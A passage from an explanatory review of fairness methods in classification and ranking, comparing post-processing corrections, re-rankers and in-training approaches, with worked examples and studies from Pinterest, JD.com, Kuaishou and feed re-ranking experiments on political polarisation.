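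Liu and colleagues also tested their penalty on photographs of celebrities, using a network that predicted whether people had labelled each face attractive. The gap in positive predictions between men and women fell from 51.7 points to 1.0, but accuracy fell from 78.1% to 65.1%. The other fairness methods in the test also worked during training, so the results don't show whether correcting the predictions afterwards would have lost more accuracy or less.

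### When the group is unknown

Setting a separate threshold for each group requires data on scores, groups and outcomes. Applying those thresholds also requires each new applicant's group. A company may not have that information, or the law may restrict its use in individual decisions.

When group data isn't available at decision time, the simplest correction is to move the single threshold that applies to everyone. In the lending example, approving only high scores narrows the gap in true positive rates from 30 points to 20, but it lowers overall accuracy from 77.5% to 68.75%. If the lender knew each person's group, it could make the error rates exactly equal and still get 70% accuracy. Many in-training methods, including the reductions, can avoid this problem by using group data only during training.

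A correction can also use an estimate of each person's group. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, work out the most accurate way to do this when a model chooses among several answers. For demographic parity, the program gives each answer $i$ the adjusted score

$$\beta_i(x)=\eta_i(x)+\sum_a\lambda_{i,a}\left(1-\frac{p_a(x)}{\omega_a}\right)$$

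and chooses the answer with the highest one. Here $\eta_i(x)$ is the probability that answer $i$ is correct for a person with features $x$, $p_a(x)$ is the probability that this person belongs to group $a$, and $\omega_a$ is the group's share of the population. The weights $\lambda_{i,a}$ depend on the permitted gap.

Suppose a program sorts job applicants into engineering, design and sales, and it sends too many people from group A to engineering. Each of the two groups makes up half of the applicants. The weight for engineering and group A is 0.1, and all other weights are zero. One applicant has a 50% probability of suiting engineering and 45% of suiting design. If, based on their features, the applicant has a 90% chance of belonging to group A, the adjustment for engineering is $0.1\times(1-0.9/0.5)=-0.08$. The engineering score falls to 0.42, below the 0.45 for design, so the program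 chooses design. If the chance is only 20%, the adjustment is +0.06 and the program chooses engineering.

If the features carry no information about group membership, $p_a(x)$ equals $\omega_a$ for everyone and the adjustment is zero. Demographic parity needs no correction in this case, because decisions based on those features can't favour either group on average. If the features predict the group almost perfectly, the adjustment is nearly the same as one that uses the recorded group. Between these extremes, the program treats some people as likely members of the wrong group, so it may have to change more decisions to close the same gap.

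Zhang and colleagues used this result to develop both an in-training method and a correction. The first uses a reduction like that of Agarwal and colleagues, and the second adjusts a trained model's probabilities. Zhang and colleagues prove that both methods approach the best possible accuracy for the permitted gap as the amount of data grows, and neither needs a record of anyone's group at decision time. In theory, then, not having those records doesn't by itself make training better than correction. In practice, the correction depends on good estimates of both the outcome and the group, and errors in either can reduce accuracy or leave a larger gap than intended.

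### A test for images and text

Cruz and Hardt left images and text for future work. The correction may do worse on such data if a neural network's scores are further from the true probabilities than those of gradient boosting on tabular data.

A convincing test would apply their procedure to many photographs or documents with reliable group labels. Researchers would train the same network many times, both for accuracy alone and with each fairness method, and give every method the same amount of computation. If a model trained for fairness were clearly more accurate than the corrected model at the same gap between groups, that would show that correcting predictions afterwards loses accuracy on that kind of data.

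The researchers should also repeat the test without group data at decision time, using estimated groups for the correction, and include both small and large networks. Woodworth and colleagues' second example suggests that correction is most likely to fail in small networks, because a model that can use only a few features may leave out those needed for a fair decision.

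## Can scoring items one at a time produce the best list?

Items in a list compete for positions, whereas a lender can approve one applicant without refusing another. Most ranking systems still score each item separately and sort by score, as X does with its posts. *Scoring Is Not Enough* (Singh, Kash and Ohannessian, 2026) proves that when a developer wants lists to be both useful and fair, this method can fail to produce the best ones, even with unlimited data. This is a strong argument for handling fairness in a step that works on the whole list, but it doesn't show whether a developer should write that step by hand or train it.

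### Scorability

Singh and colleagues measure a list's utility $U$ and its unfairness $V$ as

$$U=\sum_i w_i r_i,\qquad V=\left|\frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{i\in a}w_i r_i-\frac{1}{n_b}\sum_{i\in b}w_i r_i\right|.$$

Here $r_i$ is the relevance of the item in position $i$, and $w_i$ is a weight that falls further down the list. The query contains $n_a$ items from group $a$ and $n_b$ from group $b$. If the list ranks job candidates, $V$ is the difference between the groups in how much consideration the average candidate gets. When a query contains only one group, $V$ is zero. The developer wants the highest value of

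$$T=\alpha U-(1-\alpha)V,$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1 and sets how much utility counts.

If only utility counts, sorting by relevance gives the best list, because $U$ is a sum over items. But an item's effect on $V$ depends on how many items from each group are in the query.

Singh and colleagues call a pair of measures scorable at a given $\alpha$ if, for any items and any query frequencies, some scoring function achieves the highest possible average $T$. The developer may choose the function knowing those frequencies and every item's true relevance and group. The only restriction is that an item's score can't depend on which other items are in the query.

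### A case that no score gets right

Suppose each query has three items, all with a relevance of 1, and each item is equally likely to belong to group A or group B. The positions have the same weights as in NDCG, which are 1, 0.63 and 0.5. Items from the same group are identical, so they get the same score. A score can therefore put all the A items first or all the B items first, but it can't put a B item between two A items. Utility is the same in every order, and unfairness is:

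| Query | A first | B first | Single item in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One A, two B | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Two A, one B | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.12 |

If one group has to come first, putting the larger group first is fairer, because a single item at the top gets much more weight than the average of the two below it. A score that always puts A first does this only when A is the larger group. Its average unfairness across the two kinds of query is 0.375, and a score that always puts B first does no better. Choosing the better of the two orders for each query would lower the average to 0.32, and putting the single item in the middle would lower it to 0.12.

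The groups can be ordered in only two ways, so a developer could try both without calculating a gradient. The difficulty therefore doesn't come from differentiability, and a smoother surrogate, an unbiased estimator or more data wouldn't add a third order.

The general proof uses the same idea and applies whenever fairness has any weight. It compares only the two orders that keep each group together. Those orders tie when position weights fall in equal steps, so the proof excludes such weights. Scoring items one at a time can still miss the best list in that case. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, either group order leaves a gap of 1.5 in the example, while putting the single item in the middle leaves no gap.

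Adding randomness to the scores only partly helps. A Plackett–Luce model that gives all three items the same score shuffles them, which lowers the average unfairness from 0.375 to 0.29. Singh and colleagues prove that no independent random scores can reach the optimum in every case. Such scores sometimes put the groups in the worse order by chance. A program that reversed the groups in only those lists and left the rest unchanged would do better.

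This second proof depends on measuring the gap in each list before averaging. In their 2019 work on training for fair exposure, Ashudeep Singh and Thorsten Joachims instead averaged each group's exposure over many random lists and then measured the gap. By that measure, shuffling the three items is perfectly fair, because each item gets the same average weight. That may suit a site that shows thousands of people the results of the same search, but it is harder to defend when one employer sees one list and hires from it.

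The shortfall also depends on how much the items differ in relevance. For queries of nine equally relevant items, Singh and colleagues prove that even the best item-by-item scoring falls short of the highest average $T$ by at least $0.05\,(1-\alpha)$. In simulations, the shortfall was about six times this minimum, because the best lists mixed the groups. It disappeared when one group's items were much more relevant than the other's, because utility then determined the order.

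Some fairness goals concern many queries together, such as whether a category of films reaches a wide enough audience. In an example with five kinds of item, the highest possible utility with no fairness goal was 13.36. Removing the fairness gap across all queries reduced utility to 11.75 with the best fixed score, but only to 13.21 with a program that chose an order for every possible query. These figures aren't exact, because at two settings of $\alpha$ the supposedly optimal program did slightly worse than the best score. The comparison also includes only single scores. Alternating between two scores might recover some of the lost utility, as mixtures of classifiers do, because opposite gaps can cancel across queries.

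### Greedy selection and beam search

Singh and colleagues tested two simple re-rankers. Both sort each group by estimated relevance and fill the list from the top, considering only the best remaining item from each group. Greedy selection adds whichever item gives the partial list a higher $T$. Beam search extends each of several partial lists with either group's best remaining item, then keeps the best few of the resulting lists.

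Suppose only fairness counts, and a query has one A item with a relevance of 0.6 and two B items with a relevance of 1. If we divide by each group's full size, starting with A gives a gap of 0.6 and starting with B gives 0.5, so greedy selection starts with B. Its final order is B, A, B, with a gap of 0.37. The order A, B, B has a gap of only 0.03. A beam search that keeps two partial lists finds this order because it keeps both openings after the first step.

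The researchers used a beam of four, so with two groups the program compares at most eight partial lists at each position. Checking every order of ten items would mean comparing about 3.6 million lists.

Their synthetic test used five kinds of item, with relevance from 1 to 5 and alternating groups. Each query had eight items. The position weights were $1/(\log_2(\text{position})+1)$, which fall faster at the top than those in the worked case. The problem was small enough to check every order of every query and all 120 ways of ranking the five kinds by score.

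A Plackett–Luce model trained on $T$ had almost the same trade-off curve as the best of the 120 scores, and both were well below the curve for the best possible lists. This is the paper's most convincing result because it rules out poor training as the explanation for the gap. Greedy selection did better than either kind of scoring and came close to the best lists when $\alpha$ was above 0.5. Beam search came even closer, especially when fairness counted for more, although it sometimes missed the fairest order.

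The results on real data are harder to interpret because the methods used different kinds of models. One test ranked defendants in the COMPAS data, ten at a time, by a risk score for violent crime, with race as the group. Beam search matched or beat the Plackett–Luce model when $\alpha$ was 0.2 or higher. Below 0.2, the Plackett–Luce model lost utility as it reduced unfairness, while beam search kept utility high and unfairness low. The re-rankers used relevance estimates from gradient boosting, while the Plackett–Luce model was linear. Singh and colleagues treat the two as equally capable, although gradient boosting can learn patterns that a linear model can't.

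In a test on film ratings, the re-rankers did about as well as the Plackett–Luce model when they also used a linear model to estimate relevance. They did better only with gradient boosting. Cruz and Hardt found the same problem of unequal base models in comparisons of fair classifiers. However, both relevance models predicted the ratings poorly, so the re-rankers had only poor estimates of relevance to use.

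A test on German credit data was a more even comparison because the relevance estimates came from logistic regression, which is also linear. Both re-rankers clearly beat the Plackett–Luce model, and training that model with a second method gave similar results. The dataset has only 1,000 people, and the researchers had to add randomness to the re-rankers because the relevance estimates were noisy.

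The theory assumes that the developer knows each item's relevance, but in practice the re-rankers depend on estimates of it. The theory also covers only one family of fairness measures. Some researchers instead define fairness as a property of the scores, for example by requiring that they reveal little about an item's group. Singh and colleagues say that scoring items one at a time may be enough for such goals.

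### Models that take the other items into account

The proofs don't apply to a model whose scores can depend on the whole query. In a list-refinement model, each item's new score depends on the other candidates, usually through attention. With the three identical items, such a model could count the items in each group and put the larger group first. To place the single item in the middle, it would also need a way to tell identical items apart, such as their positions in the incoming list. A generator can do this more directly because it picks items one after another and takes its earlier picks into account.

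JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, fills its homepage using a generator, a model that picks and orders 10 products from a pool of 30 (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *DEGR*). This allows about $10^{14}$ different lists. During training, a separate reward model scores lists. It predicts clicks and purchases for each product, and whether the list as a whole will keep the user interested. A list can count as a success even if the user clicks nothing on it, as long as they scroll on and click something later. Such lists get up to four times as much weight when the available products look unpromising.

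The generator's loss has three parts. One teaches it to imitate lists that JD has already shown, and another makes lists with higher rewards more likely. The third is a diversity constraint, which is a set-level objective with an ordinary gradient. It is needed because the generator picks up to six products at the same time to save computation, and these parallel picks tend to be too similar. The constraint penalizes the average squared similarity between their embeddings, so a pair with a similarity of 0.8 adds 16 times as much to the loss as a pair with a similarity of 0.2.

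JD tested the model for seven days against its existing list-refinement model, both with and without the constraint:

| Version | Clicks per user | Products shown |
|---|---|---|
| With diversity constraint | +1.22% | +0.20% |
| Without it | +0.72% | +0.20% |

The test suggests that a diversity term in the loss can increase clicks. But Zhao and colleagues report neither a margin of error for the difference between the versions nor a measure of how varied the lists became. The constraint acts on products picked in parallel, so some of the gain may come from correcting a side effect of that faster method.

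Kuaishou, the company behind OneRec, has tested a list-refinement model on a video platform with more than 100 million daily users. In *Denoising Neural Reranker for Recommender Systems*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2025) treat the scores from earlier stages as noisy predictions of what users will do. During training, a second network generates misleading scores, and the re-ranker learns to recover users' actual responses from them. The trained model rescores 50 videos, and the system shows the top six.

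In a live test lasting at least a week, the new and old models each received 12.5% of traffic. The number of videos watched was 1.09% higher with the new model. Watch time fell by 0.09% and the share rate by 0.76%, but neither change was statistically significant. The new model has no fairness or diversity term. In offline tests, Mao and colleagues found slightly higher coverage, which usually means the fraction of the catalogue that appears in anyone's recommendations. Coverage can rise while each person's list stays just as repetitive. The experiment shows that a learned re-ranker can improve a live system, but it provides little evidence about training for diversity.

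### Re-ranking or training on the goal?

These models fit both descriptions. For the main ranker they are post-processing, but they also learn their own parameters from a loss or reward, which can include the second goal. The methods differ in two separate ways:

| Method | Depends on the other items | Where the second goal enters |
|---|---|---|
| Plackett–Luce scorer | No | Training objective |
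| Greedy selection and beam search | Yes | Formula applied to each list |
| Kuaishou's list-refinement model | Yes | No second goal |
| DEGR | Yes | Training loss |

Singh and colleagues' theorems concern only whether a method takes the other items into account when it ranks each one. So they are a reason not to enforce fairness by training a separate score for each item, but not a reason to avoid training in general.

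A trained re-ranker is harder to adjust than a formula such as the one beam search uses. DEGR's diversity weight is part of its loss, so changing it means retraining the re-ranker, though not the main model. *ReAlign* (Yan and Li, 2025) describes a similar trade-off in a design from the finance company Intuit Credit Karma. Staff set the weights for clicks, watch time and other goals by hand in a reward model, but only the generator trained on that reward runs when a user makes a request. A new weight therefore has no effect on users until the company retrains the generator.

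Yan and Li also explain why a company might accept this drawback. List-refinement models score items in the context of the old order but don't search for the best new order. A generator trained on whole-list rewards learns to produce good orders directly, so it doesn't have to compare many lists for every request. Yan and Li have tested their version only offline, on engagement goals.

### Comparing methods on lists

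*FairDiverse* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is a software toolkit with 29 methods for making search results and recommendations fairer or more diverse. The researchers used it to test in-training methods and re-rankers on data about video games. They used the Gini index, which is 0 when every category gets an equal share, to measure how evenly the top ten recommendations covered game categories. The in-training methods scored between 0.67 and 0.75, and the re-rankers scored between 0.14 and 0.53. The researchers conclude that re-ranking did better on fairness and diversity but often lost some accuracy.

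The difference is large, but the two sets of methods started from different base models, and the results don't show how uneven either model's recommendations were to begin with. The accuracy figures aren't comparable either, because NDCG for the re-rankers measured how well the new list preserved the quality of the original one. It was at least 0.93 for the re-rankers and at most 0.32 for the in-training methods. All the methods ran with default settings, and Xu and colleagues say they did not aim to compare models.

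The re-rankers also differed greatly. CP-Fair had a Gini index of 0.44 and an NDCG of 0.998, while FairRec did worse on both, with 0.51 and 0.953. A developer who picked an unsuitable re-ranker could therefore get both lower accuracy and a less even mix.

A second experiment gives a cleaner comparison between hand-written and learned re-rankers. It used 198 web searches, and every method reordered the same top 50 documents. The measure was a version of NDCG that rewards covering new aspects of a subject:

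| Re-ranker | How it works | Score for top ten |
|---|---|---|
| xQuAD | Fixed formula | 0.284 |
| PM2 | Fixed formula | 0.368 |
| DALETOR | Trained for diversity | 0.373 |
| Claude 3.5 | Language model with written instructions | 0.408 |
| DESA | Trained for diversity | 0.445 |

Training helped DESA considerably, but DALETOR barely beat the better formula and did worse than a language model given only written instructions. *FairDiverse* classifies all five methods as post-processing, although DESA and DALETOR learned diversity through a loss. We therefore can't tell from its comparison of in-training methods with re-rankers whether learning the goal helps.

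To find out, researchers would have to vary one thing at a time. They could train one model that scores each item alone and another that takes the whole list as input, using the same features, data and objective for both. They would give beam search relevance estimates from an equally capable model. Every method would reorder the same candidates over the full range of $\alpha$, and the researchers would measure fairness both in each list and on average. They would then need a live test, because old click data can't show how people would have responded to lists they never saw.

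If Singh and colleagues have identified the main obstacle, the trained model that sees the whole list should come close to beam search, while the model that scores each item separately should fall behind. If both trained models fall behind, the training method is also part of the problem.

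## What a final layer cannot repair

A re-ranker that works on the whole list can find better orders than a model that scores each item separately, but it can only use the candidates that earlier stages pass on. Suppose one group should fill 20% of a 50-item list but makes up only 2% of a pool of 500 candidates. The list needs ten of the group's items and the pool has exactly ten, so the re-ranker has to take them all, however little they interest the user. If the group makes up only 1% of the pool, it has five items and the target is impossible.

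A pool that has just enough items from a group on average will often have too few. If ten items are needed and the group makes up 2% of candidates on average, a pool of 500 will contain ten on average. But if the number varies at random, about 46% of requests will have fewer than ten. To have at least ten in 99% of requests, the pool would need more than 900 candidates.

Putting fairness into the ranker's loss wouldn't solve a shortage of candidates, because the ranker scores the same 500 items. Such a shortage is a reason to change retrieval, the training data or the catalogue.

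Filters on generative models have a similar limit. A filter could have blocked Gemini's historically inaccurate images of German soldiers, but it couldn't have produced accurate ones. Generating several drafts helps only if some of them are acceptable. If each draft has a 2% chance of being acceptable, ten independent drafts will include at least one acceptable draft 18% of the time, and raising that to 95% takes about 150 drafts.

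### Longer lists or different training data

Re-rankers usually produce fairer results when they have more candidates to choose from. *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* (Mansoury, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested several re-rankers that chose ten items from 20, 50 or 100 candidates. Longer candidate lists spread exposure over more items but made the recommendations less accurate and took more time to re-rank. On film ratings, one re-ranker took about 3.7 times as long with 100 candidates as with 20.

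The researchers trace part of the problem to the ratings that the recommendation model learns from. In the MovieLens data, about 20% of films have about 65% of the ratings, and the popular films also tend to get higher ones. The researchers call this combination multifactorial bias. To reduce it, they replace each rating with a percentile,

$$100\times\frac{\text{position}}{n+1},$$

where $n$ is the number of ratings the item has and the position comes from sorting them from lowest to highest. Tied ratings all take the last position among them.

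Suppose one film has the ratings 3 and 4 and seven 5s. The 4 is the second lowest of the nine ratings, so it becomes 20. Another film has one 2, three 3s, four 4s and one 5, so a 4 becomes 80. The same rating is weak praise for a film that almost everyone loves and strong praise for one with mixed reviews.

A model trained on percentiles gave the re-rankers better candidates. The table compares one re-ranker choosing from 20 candidates, after training on percentiles, with the same re-ranker choosing from 100, after training on the original ratings:

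| Data | NDCG | Share of catalogue recommended | Evenness of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodreads | +58% | +31% | +20% |
| MovieLens | +80% | +36% | +84% |
| Google Local | +208% | +7% | −12% |
| Yelp | +38% | +62% | +109% |

The shorter list also cut the running time by about three quarters. Some of the NDCG gain comes from the shorter list itself, which keeps the re-ranker closer to the model's top choices. The fairness gains are more informative, because shorter lists normally make exposure less even.

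All these tests used old ratings, and the re-ranking tests used only one type of recommendation model. The transformation also needs items with enough varied ratings, so it can't help a platform that records only clicks or an item that everyone rates 3. Where it works, it makes the results fairer without adding a fairness term to the loss.

### Pinterest changes retrieval

*Representation Online Matters* (Silva, Juneja et al., 2023) describes how Pinterest made its fashion and beauty results show a wider range of skin tones. The company changed both retrieval and ranking and tested the changes on live traffic. It measured diversity as the share of requests for which every skin tone range appears near the top, usually in the first ten relevant images. A re-ranker can't add a range that is missing from the candidate pool, so diversity after retrieval limits diversity after ranking.

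Pinterest started with a re-ranker that takes the best remaining image from each range in turn. It later switched to a determinantal point process, which also considers relevance. It then changed retrieval in a different way for each part of the site:

| Part of Pinterest | Change to retrieval | Diversity gain from simple re-ranker | Later gain from retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Require a minimum share from underrepresented ranges | 250% | 14% |
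| Related products | Keep the closest matches in each range | 270% | About 1% |
| New users' home feed | Fetch up to twice as many candidates, then select a mix | 650% | 63% |

The percentages make the retrieval gains look smaller than they are, because retrieval was improving results that re-ranking had already improved. If 5% of new users' feeds originally showed every range, re-ranking would raise that to 37.5%, and the change to retrieval would then raise it to about 61%. Retrieval's gain of about 24 percentage points is not far below re-ranking's 32.5. This assumes that the retrieval test started from the re-ranked feed.

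For related products, the retrieval change increased diversity in the candidate pool by 8%, but little of that increase reached the final list. Silva and colleagues think the ranking stage needs further tuning to use the more varied pool. Some systems need a more varied pool, but that isn't always enough.

Pinterest doesn't use skin tone to train its ranking models, so it improved diversity at two stages without putting the goal into a ranker's loss. Engagement generally stayed level or rose in its tests. But neither stage can make up for images missing from the catalogue.

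### Reward training can weaken the candidate list

Training a model to improve its first few results can make it a worse source of candidates. In *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a small language model that generates codes for products, much as Kuaishou's OneRec does for videos. They first trained it to predict the next product in each shopper's history. They then trained it with GRPO, in which the model proposed 16 products at a time and received a reward when one matched the recorded product.

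The researchers measured how often the shopper's actual next product was among the model's first $K$ choices. These are the results for office products:

| $K$ | Before reward training | After reward training | Reward training with a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.0% | 16.4% | 16.9% |
| 50 | 25.7% | 24.2% | 26.3% |
| 100 | 31.9% | 29.2% | 32.2% |
| 500 | 52.8% | 47.7% | 52.1% |

A re-ranker with 500 candidates would have the right product available for 528 of every 1,000 shoppers before reward training, but only 477 afterward. A re-ranker that uses only the first ten candidates would do slightly better after reward training. On the other four datasets, the drop with 500 candidates ranged from almost nothing to 1.5 percentage points.

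The loss further down the list occurs because the data record only one next purchase, although several products may be suitable. Someone who buys a printer might next buy paper or ink. If this shopper bought paper, training lowers the score for ink, and the change carries over to similar shoppers who did buy ink. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalties for unrecorded products, this loss disappeared, and so did the gain at the top. When they used only the penalties, the figure at 500 fell by 19 to 21 points.

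Their correction adds a loss term that preserves the earlier model's relative scores for some products outside the 16 proposals. It reversed most of the decline on office products and kept the gain at the top of the ranking. A developer who plans to re-rank can therefore train the earlier model with that step in mind.

Pinterest's newer retrieval model, PinGER, had a similar problem. Chen and colleagues report that its recall, the share of relevant items it finds, collapses unless training includes a term that ties PinGER to the original model. This finding doesn't show what happened to the range of skin tones.

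Chen and colleagues didn't test a later re-ranker or measure how reward training affects particular groups. Products that the model rarely proposes avoid the penalties and can move up, so a group of rarely recommended products might even gain places in the pool. Developers would have to measure the group's supply in the pool directly.

### Fair parts and unfair systems

Even with enough candidates, a system built from fair components can be unfair, as Dwork and Ilvento show in *Fairness Under Composition* (2018). They also show that seemingly unfair components can be carefully combined into a fair system. They focus mainly on whether a system treats similar people similarly, but extend their results to many measures of fairness between groups.

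Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job. A résumé filter would pass 50 from each group, and so would a skills test if everyone took it. In group A, the two steps pass mostly the same people, and 40 pass both. In group B, they pass mostly different people, and only 10 pass both. Each step satisfies demographic parity by itself, but together they select 40% of group A and 10% of group B.

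Correcting an earlier filter can also unbalance the final selection. If the filter passes 60 people from group A and 40 from group B, a later step can select 20 from each by accepting a third of those from A and half of those from B. If another team then corrects the filter to pass 50 from each group, the unchanged later step selects about 17 from A and 25 from B.

A re-ranker that copies the mix in the pool avoids this problem but keeps any imbalance already in the pool. LinkedIn's layer is designed to give each group the same share of the results as it has among the members who match a search. If the matching step missed many qualified women, the final list would also have too few of them and still meet its target.

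Recommendation systems can also be unfair when groups want different things. Suppose a job site predicts clicks and applications perfectly for everyone. Group A gives 90% of the weight to clicks and 10% to applications, while group B does the reverse:

| Job | Chance of click | Chance of application | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30% | 5% | 0.275 | 0.075 |
| Q | 10% | 15% | 0.105 | 0.145 |

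If the site gives the two predictions equal weight, it recommends job P to everyone. Group A gets its better option, while group B gets about half the value it could have had. Hsu and colleagues propose finding better shared weights with Bayesian optimisation, which tries different settings on users and needs no gradient. Their objective rewards total value and penalises the gap between groups. If both parts count equally, job P scores $0.35-0.20=0.15$ and job Q scores $0.25-0.04=0.21$, so the site would switch everyone to Q. The switch narrows the gap, but group A loses more than group B gains.

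If retrieval selects jobs only for clicks and leaves Q out of the pool, no choice of weights can help. Hsu and colleagues note that companies often judge retrieval by a single outcome and may have a separate team manage it. They propose measuring retrieval by the value of the best item it finds, counting all relevant outcomes.

### When the corrected list becomes training data

Many recommendation systems learn from how people respond to their earlier recommendations. A re-ranker that changes what people see therefore also changes the data used to train the next model, which can make that model fairer or less fair.

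Suppose a system shows a small publisher's articles to the 100 readers most likely to want them, and 10% click. A re-ranker then shows the articles to 900 more readers, and 3% of them click. Total clicks rise from 10 to 37, but the click rate falls from 10% to 3.7%. A model that learns from total clicks will rank the publisher higher, while one that learns from the publisher's click rate will rank it lower. A model with good information about each reader could learn which readers want the articles.

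In the second case, the re-ranker has to make larger changes after each round of training. A company that looks only at the final list might not notice, because the re-ranker could keep meeting its target while the underlying ranking got worse.

Pinterest saw an early sign of the more favourable outcome. After it diversified related products, people engaged with images showing a wider range of skin tones. Silva and colleagues suggest that this richer engagement data could improve later models, but leave that question to future work.

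### Evidence that the last step can matter by itself

Some goals require removing items from the top of a list, which is easier for a re-ranker than adding scarce ones because removal requires only enough other items to fill the gaps. The best evidence comes from an experiment on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign, reported in *Science* in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025).

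An earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes and Partisan Animosity* (2024), reports that participants installed a browser extension that changed their X feeds without the company's involvement. A language model scored political posts for eight kinds of partisan hostility and antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. The extension treated a post as hostile if it showed at least four of the eight.

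The study lasted ten days, and the feeds changed only during the last seven. Of the 1,256 participants who finished, 727 were in an experiment that moved hostile posts down the feed and 529 were in one that added such posts. Each experiment had its own control group. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm):

| Change to feed | Effect on warmth | 95% confidence interval |
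|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | +2.11 | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More hostile posts | −2.48 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while using X, but not in the survey afterward. The researchers found no significant effect on engagement, such as time spent or the rate of likes.

Hostile posts made up about 11% of the feed before the change, so the extension had plenty of other posts to show instead. It didn't delete anything, co-author Chenyan Jia told Northeastern University. To show people more hostility, the researchers had to bring in posts from other participants' feeds, so only the experiment that reduced hostility tests re-ranking alone.

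The effect was small and its confidence interval almost included zero, but the two experiments found effects in the same direction. They show that changing the last step can affect people even when the underlying recommender stays the same, but not whether training that recommender to avoid hostile posts would work better.

A larger trial also found a small effect. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, compared five alternative feeds with the normal ones among 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 election. On average, the alternatives reduced an index of political hostility by 0.027 standard deviations. They also narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 points out of 100.

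Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Participants reported slightly worse experiences, and the researchers found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, including one that restored chronological feeds, had found no effect on polarisation.

The extension in the larger trial received only the top 30 to 50 posts from each platform, and three of the five alternatives added posts from elsewhere. When the researchers analysed the alternatives separately, two reduced polarisation significantly. One promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones without adding new posts, while the other added news stories. The trial therefore supports both reordering a feed and adding posts to it.

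A final layer can also learn from data while the main model stays fixed. In *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) train a small network that adds adjustments to a recommender's scores to spread exposure more evenly between sellers. They report large fairness gains with negligible loss of accuracy on three public datasets. The network calculates each adjustment from information about the user and the item, which a rule based only on the scores lacks. But like any re-ranker, it can't recommend an item that isn't among its candidates.

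### Finding the stage that needs to change

A developer can test for a shortage by finding the best list that re-ranking the current pool could produce. Suppose the list needs ten items from a group, and the group's best ten in the pool have an average relevance of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the group's best ten in the whole catalogue average 0.7, retrieval is missing suitable items, but if they also average 0.3, the company needs new items or a lower target.

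That test depends on accurate relevance scores, which may themselves be biased against the group. A live experiment can check the result by testing the old and new retrieval systems, each with and without the re-ranker. If people respond better to the re-ranked list when its candidates come from the new system, the old system's candidates were limiting the re-ranked list. The developer should measure the gap between groups after every stage, because equal pass rates at each stage don't guarantee an equal result.

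Testing for feedback takes longer. A company could use the re-ranker for a random half of its users, train one copy of the ranking model on each half's data, and compare the lists the two copies produce before re-ranking. If the copy trained on re-ranked traffic ranks the group lower, the company should change how the model learns from users' responses to re-ranked lists.
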